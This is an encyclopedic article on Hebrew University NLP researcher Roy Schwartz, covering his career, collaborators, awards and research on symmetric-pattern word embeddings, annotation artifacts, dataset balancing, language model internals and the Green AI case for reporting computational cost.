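# Roy Schwartz: career and research in natural language processing

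## Career, collaborators and recognition

Roy Schwartz is an associate professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds programs to analyse or produce human language, such as machine translation systems and chatbots. In his best-known article, *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues asked researchers to judge work in artificial intelligence by how much computation it requires as well as by its accuracy. Much of his other research concerns the datasets NLP depends on and the inner workings of language models.

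Almost every current NLP program is a model, a large mathematical function whose output depends on numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those parameters using example data. To build a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and hostile, for instance, a researcher collects labelled reviews, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch of guesses to bring later guesses closer to the labels. Inference means running the trained model on new input, such as an unlabelled review. A single inference takes very little computation compared with training. But search engines and translation services run inference at enormous scale, and Schwartz argued in a podcast interview, Practical AI's *Green AI* (2021), that inference probably accounts for more of the field's carbon emissions than training does.

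A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring method that researchers use to compare models. Because everyone tests on the same questions, a team in Jerusalem can compare its results with those of a team in Seattle. But any flaw in the questions affects every comparison, and Schwartz has spent a good part of his career studying such flaws.

### Jerusalem, Seattle and back

Schwartz worked as a software engineer before he studied computer science, first in the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps (2001–2003) and then at the security company Check Point (2004–2005), according to Schwartz's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). He took a B.Sc. in computer science and cognitive science at the Hebrew University in 2008. While still an undergraduate he designed and taught a graduate course in the Perl programming language. He stayed for an M.Sc. (2011) and a Ph.D. (2016), both under Ari Rappoport. His thesis, *Pattern-Based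 Methods for Improved Lexical Semantics and Word Embeddings*, dealt with ways of reading the meaning of words off the phrases in which they occur. (A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, arranged so that words close in meaning have similar lists.)

In 2016 Schwartz moved to Seattle as a postdoctoral researcher at both the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. His host was Noah A. Smith, an NLP researcher affiliated with both. In 2019 Schwartz became a research scientist on the institute's AllenNLP team. He returned to Jerusalem in the summer of 2020 as a senior lecturer, the Israeli equivalent of an assistant professor.

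Schwartz was promoted from senior lecturer to associate professor between the summer of 2024 and September 2025, most likely in autumn 2024. The announcement of his talk in Haifa on 30 July 2024, Technion's *Green AI* (2024), lists him as senior lecturer. The syllabus of his seminar on efficient NLP, Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *ייעול כלים להבנת שפה טבעית* (2024), last updated on 29 October, uses the title "Prof.", which Israeli universities reserve for associate and full professors. Neither document is conclusive, since speakers' biographies can be out of date and a syllabus system may add a lecturer's current title to an old page. The notice of a Chicago lecture on 9 September 2025, UChicago CS's *On the Secret Language of Large Language Models* (2025), explicitly gives his rank as associate professor. In May 2026 he was still running his laboratory in Jerusalem, with no sign of a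 further change of post.

His papers can be confused with those of other researchers named Roy Schwartz. The computer science bibliography DBLP lists him as *Roy Schwartz 0001* and has separate entries for a Roy Schwartz at the Technion in Haifa and another at University College London's Institute of Health Informatics. The Technion researcher is easier to mistake for him because the July 2024 talk took place at the Technion.

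### Collaborators

Schwartz wrote his first papers in Rappoport's group. In 2011 and 2012 he worked with Omri Abend and Rappoport on parsing, the task of recovering a sentence's grammatical structure. In the 2011 paper, they and Roi Reichart examined how to score a parser fairly when linguists disagree about some of the links between words that it has to find. Schwartz then worked with Oren Tsur and Moshe Koppel on a paper about identifying who wrote very short messages. From 2014 to 2016 Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport wrote three papers on symmetric patterns, which are phrase templates such as "X and Y" whose two words can usually change places, suggesting that they are alike in meaning. Symmetric patterns became the main subject of his thesis.

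Smith was Schwartz's main collaborator in Seattle. Smith co-authored 24 of the 45 papers and preprints that Schwartz listed in February 2023, including several from after Schwartz's return to Jerusalem.

Jesse Dodge, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who spent most of his degree at the University of Washington, shared Schwartz's interest in how researchers report experiments and the resources experiments use. Dodge co-wrote seven of the 45 papers, including *Show Your Work* (2019), on better reporting of experimental results, and a 2022 study of the carbon emissions of cloud computing. "Green AI" grew out of conversations between the two in 2019. Smith and Oren Etzioni, then the Allen Institute's chief executive, joined them as authors. It is Etzioni's only paper with Schwartz.

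Hao Peng and Schwartz worked together mostly on model design. In 2018 they connected recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time, to older and simpler kinds of machine. They later looked for less computationally demanding forms of attention, the operation by which modern language models weigh the words of a text against one another. They were still working together in 2025, when they co-wrote a paper on why long inputs make language models less accurate. Peng also hosted Schwartz's lecture at the University of Illinois that September, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's notice, *On the Secret Language of Large Language Models* (2025).

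Schwartz's work with Swabha Swayamdipta and Yejin Choi was mainly about data. Swayamdipta co-wrote the 2018 paper on annotation artifacts, which are accidental clues that people leave when they write or label examples. Choi worked with Schwartz on tests of common sense, including SWAG (2018), a large dataset built to avoid such clues. All three, with Smith and others, wrote *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which sorts the examples in a dataset by how a model behaves on them during training.

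After returning to Jerusalem, Schwartz worked with Gabriel Stanovsky, a colleague who had also been a postdoc with Smith at the Allen Institute. In 2022 they argued that researchers cannot rid a dataset of misleading clues simply by balancing it. Stanovsky writes that his graduate course in advanced NLP, which takes about 60 students, emphasizes the topics he and Schwartz research, including efficiency and evaluation.

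Two of Schwartz's master's students became regular co-authors. Michael Hassid finished a thesis in 2022 on how much language models need the attention mechanism. Hassid and Schwartz have since written with Yossi Adi, a speech researcher, about speech models and about getting better answers from a fixed amount of computation. Yuval Reif proposed in a 2023 thesis to make models more robust by amplifying the biases in their training data, and has since studied how language models represent words. Schwartz also works with Moshe Wasserblat's group at Intel on faster inference, including speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words and a larger one checks them all at once.

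The order of names on these papers shows how his role has changed. In NLP, the first author usually does most of the hands-on work and the last usually supervises it. Schwartz was first author of six of his seven conference papers up to 2016. From 2021 to November 2025, DBLP lists him first on only one paper, the one with Stanovsky on balancing datasets, and last or near last on most of the others.

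### The laboratory's four themes

The Schwartz Lab groups its research into biases in datasets, green NLP, multimodality and understanding NLP. The work on biases covers hidden regularities in datasets that make models look more capable than they are. In green NLP, the group develops more efficient methods and better ways to report computing budgets. It aims to reduce the field's environmental footprint and keep the field open to students and researchers without much money.

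Schwartz's early work under the heading "Understanding NLP" was mathematical. He and his co-authors related neural networks to weighted finite-state automata, simple machines that read a text symbol by symbol, moving between a limited set of states and adding up a score. The comparison is useful because theorists know far more about what such automata can and cannot do than they know about neural networks. More recent work under this heading is experimental. In his 2025 Chicago lecture, Schwartz described evidence that a language model's vector for "dogs" is roughly its vector for "dog" plus another that stands for the plural.

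Schwartz told Practical AI that he enjoys connecting the study of data with the search for efficiency.

Schwartz, Stanovsky and their student Yonatan Bitton worked with other colleagues to build several multimodal benchmarks, which test models on both text and images. WinoGAViL (2022) makes a game of associating words with images. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, chose it for a featured presentation. VASR (2023) tests models on visual analogies, and WHOOPS! (2023) uses synthetic images that defy common sense.

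The later paper *Follow the Flow* (2025), by Guy Kaplan, Michael Toker, Reif, Yonatan Belinkov and Schwartz, examines programs that draw a picture from a written prompt. These programs split the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns each token into a vector that also reflects the words around it, and an image generator uses the vectors to make the picture. The researchers passed only some of the vectors to the generator and examined the resulting pictures. Often one or two tokens held the meaning of a whole expression. For "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "gate" alone was enough. Removing the redundant vectors did not harm the pictures, and it reduced errors by 21% compared with ordinary generation.

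The same study also addressed semantic leakage, where the meaning of one item in the prompt affects how another is depicted. Kaplan and his co-authors replaced the affected item's vector with one computed without the surrounding words, which reduced leakage by 85%. Neither repair involves retraining the model or changing the part that generates the image, so at least some of these mistakes must arise earlier, when the text is processed.

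### Prizes, grants and citations

Schwartz won his first research prize in 2017 in a shared task, a contest in which teams build systems for the same problem. LSDSem, a workshop on the meaning of words, sentences and longer texts, ran the Story Cloze Task, in which a system reads a short story without its last sentence and chooses the right ending from two candidates. Schwartz, Choi, Smith and three colleagues entered the best-performing system. They also studied how the instructions given to the writers had affected the style of the endings, which raised doubts about what the task measured.

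In 2018, *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* won the best paper award at RepL4NLP, a workshop on the numerical representation of language. Nelson F. Liu was the first author and Schwartz the third of five. The paper examines how the special properties of language affect learning in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network then widely used.

"Green AI" was the cover article of the December 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of computer science's main professional society, and so reached computer scientists well outside NLP. Schwartz lists the cover among his paper awards, although it was an editorial choice rather than a jury's. By May 2026 the university's record for the article showed 1,172 citations in Scopus, a database of journals and conference proceedings, which is a large number for any computer science paper. The count measures attention and does not distinguish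 papers that report the computation they used, as the article recommends, from those that only mention the article in passing.

Schwartz's newer papers have had little time to collect citations and have far fewer so far. Among the recent papers on his Hebrew University of Jerusalem profile, the most cited is a 2024 paper with Reif on the tendency of language models to favour certain answer labels, with 13 citations.

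Schwartz won a teaching award as a doctoral student, when he came first in the School of Computer Science's 2012 student evaluation survey. According to the Schwartz Lab, the result was for the 2011/12 run of Introduction to Object Oriented Programming, the main undergraduate programming course. He gave two lectures a week to between 300 and 500 students and managed 15 teaching assistants. He later turned the course into the school's first online one. Conference organisers named him an outstanding reviewer five times between 2014 and 2021.

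Most of the research money came after the return to Jerusalem. These are the main awards that Schwartz had listed by February 2023:

| Funder | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Israel Science Foundation | $225,000 | 2021–2025 |
| US National Science Foundation and US–Israel Binational Science Foundation, joint programme | $225,000 | 2021–2024 |
| Intel (research gift) | $150,000 | 2021–2024 |
| Allen Institute for AI (research gift) | $100,000 | 2020 |
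| Google (research gift) | $30,000 | 2022 |

The two foundation grants make up $450,000 of the $730,000 in the table. Intel's gift covers the years when Schwartz began publishing with Wasserblat's group.

Journalists have mainly covered the environmental side of Schwartz's work. *The New York Times*, *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* have reported on his research, and Bloomberg interviewed him in March 2023 about the carbon footprint of AI. One of the earliest interviews listed by the Schwartz Lab, for the podcast *NLP Highlights*, was about annotation artifacts.

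## Patterns in text as evidence of meaning and as misleading shortcuts

In his thesis, Schwartz treated phrases such as "cats and dogs" as evidence that two words are alike. His later work on datasets deals with patterns such as the tendency of the word "nobody" to appear in sentences that contradict other sentences. A program can find both kinds of pattern by counting, but the "nobody" pattern mostly reflects how a group of paid writers went about their task, whereas the "X and Y" pattern reflects something true about English.

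### Symmetric patterns and word similarity

Most word embeddings rely on the idea that words with similar meanings have similar neighbours. The usual method uses the few words around each occurrence and ignores grammar. It is better at finding words on the same topic than words with similar meanings. For example, "cup" and "coffee" share many neighbours, but "cup" is closer in meaning to "mug", and the two are interchangeable in most sentences.

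Symmetric patterns help to separate these two relations. "X and Y" is symmetric because people write both "cups and mugs" and "mugs and cups". "X of Y" is not, because people write "cup of coffee" but not "coffee of cup". Schwartz's slides for a talk, *Word Similarity via Symmetric Patterns*, begin with the unfinished phrase "Apples and", which most people would complete with another fruit. Symmetric patterns are imperfect, since they also match "bread and butter", but over billions of words they favour pairs of the same kind.

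In *Symmetric Pattern Based Word Embeddings for Improved Word Similarity Prediction*, Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport (2015) built word vectors from symmetric patterns. An existing algorithm found the patterns automatically by searching a large body of text for frequent templates with two open slots and one to three fixed words. It kept a template if at least 15% of the word pairs that filled the slots also occurred in the reverse order. Eleven templates passed, including "X or Y", "X as well as Y" and "from X to Y".

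The program then counted how often each pair of words filled any of these templates, in either order. The counts form a square table with about 250,000 rows, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's row is the starting point for its vector. Raw counts favour common words, so the researchers replaced each count with its positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(x, y) = max(0, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))])

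This value is high when two words appear together much more often than chance predicts, and zero when they appear together no more often than chance predicts. The average vector still had only about 300 non-zero entries. To fill the gaps, the researchers added to each vector a weighted sum of its closest vectors, typically 250.

Antonyms needed separate treatment, because "big and small" is as natural as "big and large". Two of the eleven templates, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", are especially typical of antonyms, as in "from bottom to top". The researchers built one table from these two templates and another from the remaining nine, then subtracted a multiple of the first from the second. The subtraction is optional, because a program that sorts adjectives by topic may need "big" and "small" to be close together, whereas a search engine should not confuse tall buildings with short ones.

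The main test was SimLex999, a list of 999 word pairs, each scored for similarity by about 50 people. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare a method's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking (1 means an identical order). Skip-gram, from the word2vec software, learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. The dependency version uses grammatically linked words instead of nearby ones, and GloVe fits its vectors to counts of neighbouring words.

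| Method | All pairs | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric patterns, opposites subtracted | 0.517 | 0.663 | 0.497 | 0.578 |
| Skip-gram | 0.462 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.307 |
| Dependency skip-gram | 0.436 | 0.540 | 0.449 | 0.376 |
| GloVe | 0.350 | 0.571 | 0.377 | 0.163 |

The gain on verbs is very large, but there is none on nouns. The overall lead also depends on the subtraction used to handle antonyms, without which the score falls to 0.434, below skip-gram's. On the similarity portion of wordsim353, an older test whose raters gave "life" and "death" 7.88 out of 10, Schwartz and colleagues turned the subtraction off and scored 0.728 against skip-gram's 0.792. The patterns were most useful when added to ordinary embeddings. A weighted mix of the two methods reached 0.563 on SimLex999, compared with 0.651 for an average human rater. In a follow-up, *Symmetric Patterns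 and Coordinations*, Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport (2016) concentrated on verbs and adjectives and used symmetric patterns as the contexts for learning embeddings.

### SoPa: patterns inside a neural network

A phrase either fitted one of the rigid 2015 patterns or did not. *SoPa*, short for "soft patterns" (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018), presented a neural network that learns flexible patterns, which need not be symmetric. Each pattern is a weighted finite-state automaton with its states in a row. From any state, it can read a word and move to the next state, read an extra word and stay where it is, or move on without reading to allow for a missing word. One learned pattern matched "funniest and most likeable book" by staying in the same state as it read "most".

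Every move has a score. When a move reads a word, its score depends on the word's embedding and on weights learned in training. Depending on those weights, the move may accept practically one word only, a family of similar words, or any word. The network finds each pattern's best match anywhere in the document, then passes the best scores of all its 30 to 70 patterns to a small classifier that assigns the label.

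SoPa classified 85.6% of film reviews correctly, against 84.8% for a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. On Amazon product reviews it was slightly behind, at 90.5% against 90.8%. The BiLSTM had three to six times as many parameters. SoPa's advantage was much clearer with only 100 training reviews, when it beat all four rival methods by a substantial margin, especially the BiLSTM. This is probably because a network built to look for phrases has less to learn from the examples.

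When Schwartz and colleagues removed the flexible moves, SoPa's accuracy changed little. Most of its advantage over a convolutional network, which slides a fixed-width window along the text, came from how it computes and combines scores. Without the flexible moves, and with the scores simply added up, SoPa is exactly a one-layer convolutional network, so such networks are collections of very simple automata. Researchers can inspect what SoPa has learned by listing the highest-scoring phrases, such as "mesmerizing portrait of a" and "engrossing portrait of a".

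The third test used the Story Cloze endings that Schwartz had studied in 2017. SoPa was given the endings without the stories and classified 66.5% of them correctly as right or wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether an ending is right depends on the story before it, so SoPa must have relied largely on differences in how people write right and wrong endings.

### Annotation artifacts

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which Schwartz wrote with Gururangan, Swayamdipta and others, showed the same weakness in two of the field's main benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI. Both test natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses, one of each kind for each premise they were shown.

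The researchers trained a simple off-the-shelf classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task is to classify the relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one should do little better than always choosing the most common label.

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, genres seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 52.3% | 35.2% |

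Certain words in a hypothesis tended to reveal its label. "Nobody", "no" and "never" suggested contradiction, as did "sleeping", because a sleeping person can't be doing most of the activities that premises describe. "Cat" also suggested contradiction, probably because many SNLI premises describe pictures of dogs. Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words like "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses were longer and added details that the premise did not settle, with words such as "tall", "sad" and "because". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors."

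Gururangan and colleagues then retested three of the best models, putting the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right in an "Easy" set and the rest in a "Hard" set. The strongest model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy set and 72.7% on the Hard set. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, it scored 87.6% on the Easy set and 64.1% on the Hard set. These figures show that the published scores had overstated the models' ability, but not that the models ignored the premise. Hard scores were still about twice what guessing would give, and the Hard set is unusually severe because its clues often point to the wrong label. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), by another group, addresses the same problem and tests models on datasets other than the one they were trained on.

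Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in entailed and neutral examples and becomes a clue to those labels. Schwartz and his co-authors therefore suggested in 2018 that it might be better to balance artifacts across the labels. In 2022, he argued that balancing could not solve the problem either.

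### The argument against balancing datasets

He was answering a proposal by Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, including Dodge and Smith, in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that in a test of language understanding, every link between a single word and a label is spurious. Even the word "amazing" should not help a model predict whether a film review is favourable, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In an ideal dataset with two labels, the examples containing any given word would be split evenly between the labels.

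Gardner and colleagues also showed why people rarely produce such data. Suppose a writer who thinks of an example that pairs "amazing" with a negative label discards it with probability r and starts again. The share of "amazing" examples with a positive label is then 1/(2 − r), or about 56% when r = 0.2. Collecting more data from the same writers does not bring the share back to 50%, but makes the imbalance easier to detect and easier for a model to use.

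Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accepted the point about single words and pushed it further. Their argument has four steps:

1. Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase as well as a word. "Very good" is positive, but "not very good" is not. If single words are spurious clues, so are pairs and longer combinations.
2. Stronger models can exploit these subtler clues. Dataset builders had been filtering out whatever the current models found easy, and within a year or two larger models had largely solved the new datasets. On SWAG, which Schwartz helped to build, accuracy went from 59% to 86%.
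3. Removing every clue means balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text. At that point the text says nothing about the label, and there is nothing left to learn.
4. Even a workable compromise would remove things a model ought to know. People leave most of what they mean unsaid and rely on defaults, for instance that a person who receives a gift is happy. A default is a correlation that sometimes fails.

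They illustrated the first step with a made-up training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's standard. A model can get every example right either by learning what the words mean or by memorising the four pairs. A model that memorises the pairs will label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good", and will have to guess when given "good" alone. Balancing the pairs as well would require adding "very good" with a negative label, and likewise for the others. Every phrase would then have both labels, and no model could learn anything from the set.

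The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If one adds "good", "bad", "not very good" and "not very bad" with their correct labels, single words remain balanced, "very good" now occurs once with each label, and the set is still perfectly learnable. "Not good" is still always negative, but adding a longer phrase such as "not good but brilliant" would offset that. Schwartz and Stanovsky rule out such additions by assuming that nobody can add longer texts once balancing begins. Their reasoning shows that balancing only single words is too little and balancing everything is too much, but they leave open whether something in between would work.

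The two papers also differ over what a dataset is for. Gardner and his co-authors wanted to measure whether a machine understands how words combine, and they agreed that the word "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who only wants to classify reviews. The fourth step of the 2022 argument is about what models should learn, so it is a stronger objection to balanced training data than to balanced tests.

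Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended three alternatives, none of which they presented as new. Dataset builders should include more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes meaning. Models should be able to decline to answer or ask for more information. When Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a review classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint, the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Where models already score close to humans, the field should stop training them on large task-specific datasets and instead use a few examples or none, now a common practice with language models. This avoids many of the artifacts in labelled data, but not those a model learns from its original training text.

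They conceded that balancing removes some misleading clues and can help models handle new data. They also made an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, where the aim is to stop a model from falling back on the default.

### Meaning, explanation and the inner lexicon

Models can score well by exploiting surface clues, which raises the question of whether text alone could teach them meaning. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that it could not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and held that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to that relation. One reply was that text contains indirect evidence of meaning. For example, programmers write test lines such as "assert x == 3", which are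 usually true.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith, 2021) examines this reply mathematically. In its setup, a learner can query an oracle, an idealised source that correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, without the oracle, must then use these representations to determine whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

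This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. The learner checks all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle reports that one is equal to the target. It then represents the target by that string's position in the order, so expressions with equal values always get the same number.

Learning meaning from text can become impossible when values depend on context. The proof uses a family of Python-like languages, each with a secret constant M that is either a whole number or infinity. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner tries 10, 500 and 1,000,000, and the check comes out true each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the check would fail for the next number. Whenever the learner stops, some finite M still fits all its results, so no single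 learner can handle the whole family.

The result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It concerns an infinite range of contexts. If n has an upper limit, a learner can quickly find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. The definition of success allows no mistakes, although people who understand a language make them constantly. Values in the model depend only on the surrounding text, not on the outside world. Merrill and colleagues wrote that "we do not prove anything about natural languages", though they expected natural language to be harder than code. They ran no experiments on real language models, and the theorem rules out a perfect general method without limiting how well any particular model can do. In the same year, in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that they knew of no definitive reason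 why future models could not understand language, and that scepticism "may be premature".

In the 2021 Practical AI interview, Schwartz said he was not sure that researchers could ever get models to explain their decisions reliably. Producing an explanation is easy, but it is hard to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer. He pointed out that people's accounts of their own behaviour are often rationalisations after the fact. He also wanted to know whether models mostly retrieve what they have memorised or carry out some kind of inference.

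Researchers can investigate such questions by examining and altering a model's internal vectors, without asking it for an explanation. In *From Tokens to Words*, a study from Schwartz's laboratory, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether language models internally rebuild words that were split into fragments in the input. Such splits are common, and "unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness". The researchers worked mainly with Llama2-7B, a Meta model that processes text in 32 successive layers, and saw similar trends in three other models.

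They first compared 10,000 real words with nonsense words made by shuffling the fragments. A simple classifier could tell real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy using the last fragment's vector from a middle layer. Accuracy was only 61% with the second-to-last fragment, so the signal depends on the word being complete. Next they took words that the model normally receives whole and split them, turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts". By the middle layers, the last fragment's vector was closest to the original word's vector in over 80% of cases, compared with about 40% for misspelled words.

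Words that are always split have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the last fragment's internal vector, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a word, and had the model repeat it. The model produced the full word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, the method failed at every layer, so the model's internal vocabulary, or "inner lexicon", seems to have gaps.

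The model appears to reconstruct a split word in two stages. In the first few layers, attention gathers information from the earlier fragments into the last one. Feedforward layers, which process each position separately and act partly as a memory, then supply the vector for the whole word. To test this, the researchers deleted the feedforward updates that carried the whole word, about 5% of the layers' updates. Recovery of split words fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates made almost no difference. The model also got worse at naming the capitals of countries whose names were split in two. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% after the targeted deletions and to 74% after random ones.

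This is stronger evidence than an explanation generated by a model would be, because the researchers changed the mechanism and measured the effect. However, it covers a small part of language processing, and that part looks more like retrieval from memory than inference. The researchers also put the finding to practical use by adding the reconstructed words to the model's vocabulary as single units. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained only a small component to adapt the new entries. This reduced the number of input tokens by 10.5% to 14.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

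## Green AI: the case for counting computational cost

Since 2019, Schwartz has argued that reducing the computation a model uses is a scientific result in its own right. For example, a model that processes 10% fewer tokens uses less computation for each answer.

### How the paper arose

When Dodge started his doctorate in 2013, he could run most of his experiments on a used laptop. By 2019, many NLP models no longer fitted on a single GPU, the chip researchers normally use for training, and researchers had to rent cloud machines to use them. In the Practical AI interview, Schwartz and Dodge recalled different worries about this trend. Dodge worried that access was unequal because only a tiny, well-equipped share of researchers could afford some experiments. Schwartz, who cycles to work partly to avoid driving, had noticed how much heat a GPU gives off and wondered about the field's total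 impact.

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) quantified the problem that concerned Schwartz. They measured the power that chips drew while training several well-known models, multiplied it by the published training times, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the result to carbon dioxide using the average emissions rate for American electricity. Their largest estimate, 626,155 pounds, was for a neural architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of variants of a model to find the best design. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. A single training run of a large model from the same family came to 192 pounds.

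The larger emissions figure may be much too high if the search ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The search's designers had given their training times for TPUs, but Strubell and colleagues calculated the emissions as if the search had run on GPUs because there was no public information on how much power TPUs draw. They also estimated that renting the hardware would cost $44,000 to $147,000 with TPUs and $943,000 to $3.2 million with GPUs.

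Schwartz said he was sad to see his intuition confirmed. He also conceded that the most expensive experiments might not do much environmental harm, since laboratories run only a few of them. He and Dodge contributed equally to "Green AI", which they and their co-authors released as a preprint in July 2019.

### Red AI and Green AI

Schwartz and colleagues used the name Red AI for research that improves accuracy through massive computation. In the preprint, they defined Green AI as research that produces new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". In the version published in 2020, they relaxed the definition to require only that research take computational cost into account, and an expensive experiment was Red AI only if the researchers disregarded that cost. A team that doubled its computation for a large gain in accuracy, and accounted for the increase,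 could therefore qualify as doing Green AI under the published definition but not under the preprint's.

They estimated the cost of an AI result, R, as follows:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the amount of computation needed to process one example, D is the number of examples in the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training. They usually choose it by training the model many times with different values.

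Suppose processing one example takes a billion operations, the dataset has a million examples, and the team tries 20 settings. The total is 20 quadrillion operations. If the team halves all three quantities, the total falls to 2.5 quadrillion, an eighth of the original. Because the factors multiply, halving the operations per example does not reduce the total if the team then tries twice as many settings.

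All three factors were growing. Google's BERT-large, released in 2018, had about 350 million parameters, and by mid-2019 the largest language models had 1.5 billion. BERT-large was trained on 3 billion word pieces, and its successor XLNet on 32 billion. Google researchers had trained over 12,800 networks in a single architecture search. The third factor, the number of training runs, can dominate even in an ordinary academic project. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over six months in the logs for one of their own models. Renting cloud machines would have cost $52 to $175 for one training run and $103,000 to $350,000 for all of them.

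The formula leaves out how many times training goes through the dataset. It also counts only the computation used to produce a result, not the computation a finished model uses after its public release.

To see what researchers were aiming for, Schwartz and colleagues recorded the main contribution claimed in each of 60 papers from three leading conferences. Improved accuracy was a target in 90% of the papers from ACL (an NLP conference), 80% from NeurIPS and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a gain in efficiency. The share at NeurIPS was 55%, but many of those papers offered mathematical results about how quickly a method learns, rather than systems that need less computation. If the sample was split evenly, each conference had 20 papers, which is too few to rank the conferences. The sample is large enough to show that most papers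 aimed at accuracy.

### Measuring cost in operations

To reward efficiency, researchers need a measure that gives the same answer in different laboratories. Schwartz and colleagues considered five:

| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | It is the harm itself | Depends on the local electricity supply, and so on place and time |
| Electricity | Many GPUs report it | Depends on the hardware |
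| Running time | Easy to record | Depends on the hardware and on what else the machine is doing |
| Number of parameters | Same on every machine | Models of equal size can do different amounts of work |
| Floating-point operations (FPO) | Same on every machine, and reflects the work done | Leaves out memory use |

"Green AI" recommends measuring computation in floating-point operations (FPO), the number of basic arithmetic steps. Multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a typical step in a neural network, takes a million multiplications and almost a million additions on any computer. Researchers can therefore work out a model's FPO from its design.

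Schwartz and colleagues used floating-point operations (FPO) to compare models on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. ResNeXt required almost 35% more FPO than its predecessor, ResNet, and improved accuracy by 0.5%. One pair of models is weak evidence of diminishing returns, but the researchers found the same pattern among versions of ResNet with different numbers of layers, which is a better test because those models differ only in size. They also found that the older AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations, so someone judging by parameter count would wrongly conclude that AlexNet needs more computation.

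They acknowledged that FPO has limits. It ignores memory, which can add to both energy use and expense, and two implementations of the same model can do very different amounts of work. In 2020 they added a limitation they considered more important, which is that energy use also depends on how much data moves between a computer's components. They also weakened the preprint's claim that FPO is "strongly correlated" with running time to "often correlated" in the published article.

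Other work favoured measuring environmental harm directly. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) encourages researchers to measure and publish energy use and emissions. Emissions are a better measure of climate impact, since moving a training run to a data centre with cleaner electricity reduces them without changing FPO. FPO is more useful for comparing models.

### "Show Your Work"

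Researchers usually try many hyperparameter settings, keep the model that does best on validation data (examples set aside for this purpose) and publish only that model's test score. A team that can afford 500 trials will tend to find a better setting than a team that can afford five, even if both use the same type of model. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge, Schwartz and three colleagues, presents a way to reveal this effect without further experiments. It uses the scores from all the trials to estimate the best score that a researcher should expect from a smaller number of trials, n:

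Expected best score = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here v is each observed score in turn, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The expression in square brackets is the probability that v is the best of n scores.

Suppose three trials scored 70, 75 and 80. With one trial, the expected best score is the average, 75. With two trials, treated as scores drawn at random with replacement, there are nine equally likely pairs. The higher score is 70 in one of them, 75 in three and 80 in five, so the expected best score is (70 + 3 × 75 + 5 × 80) / 9, or about 77.2. Repeating the calculation for each number of trials gives a curve of expected best score against budget.

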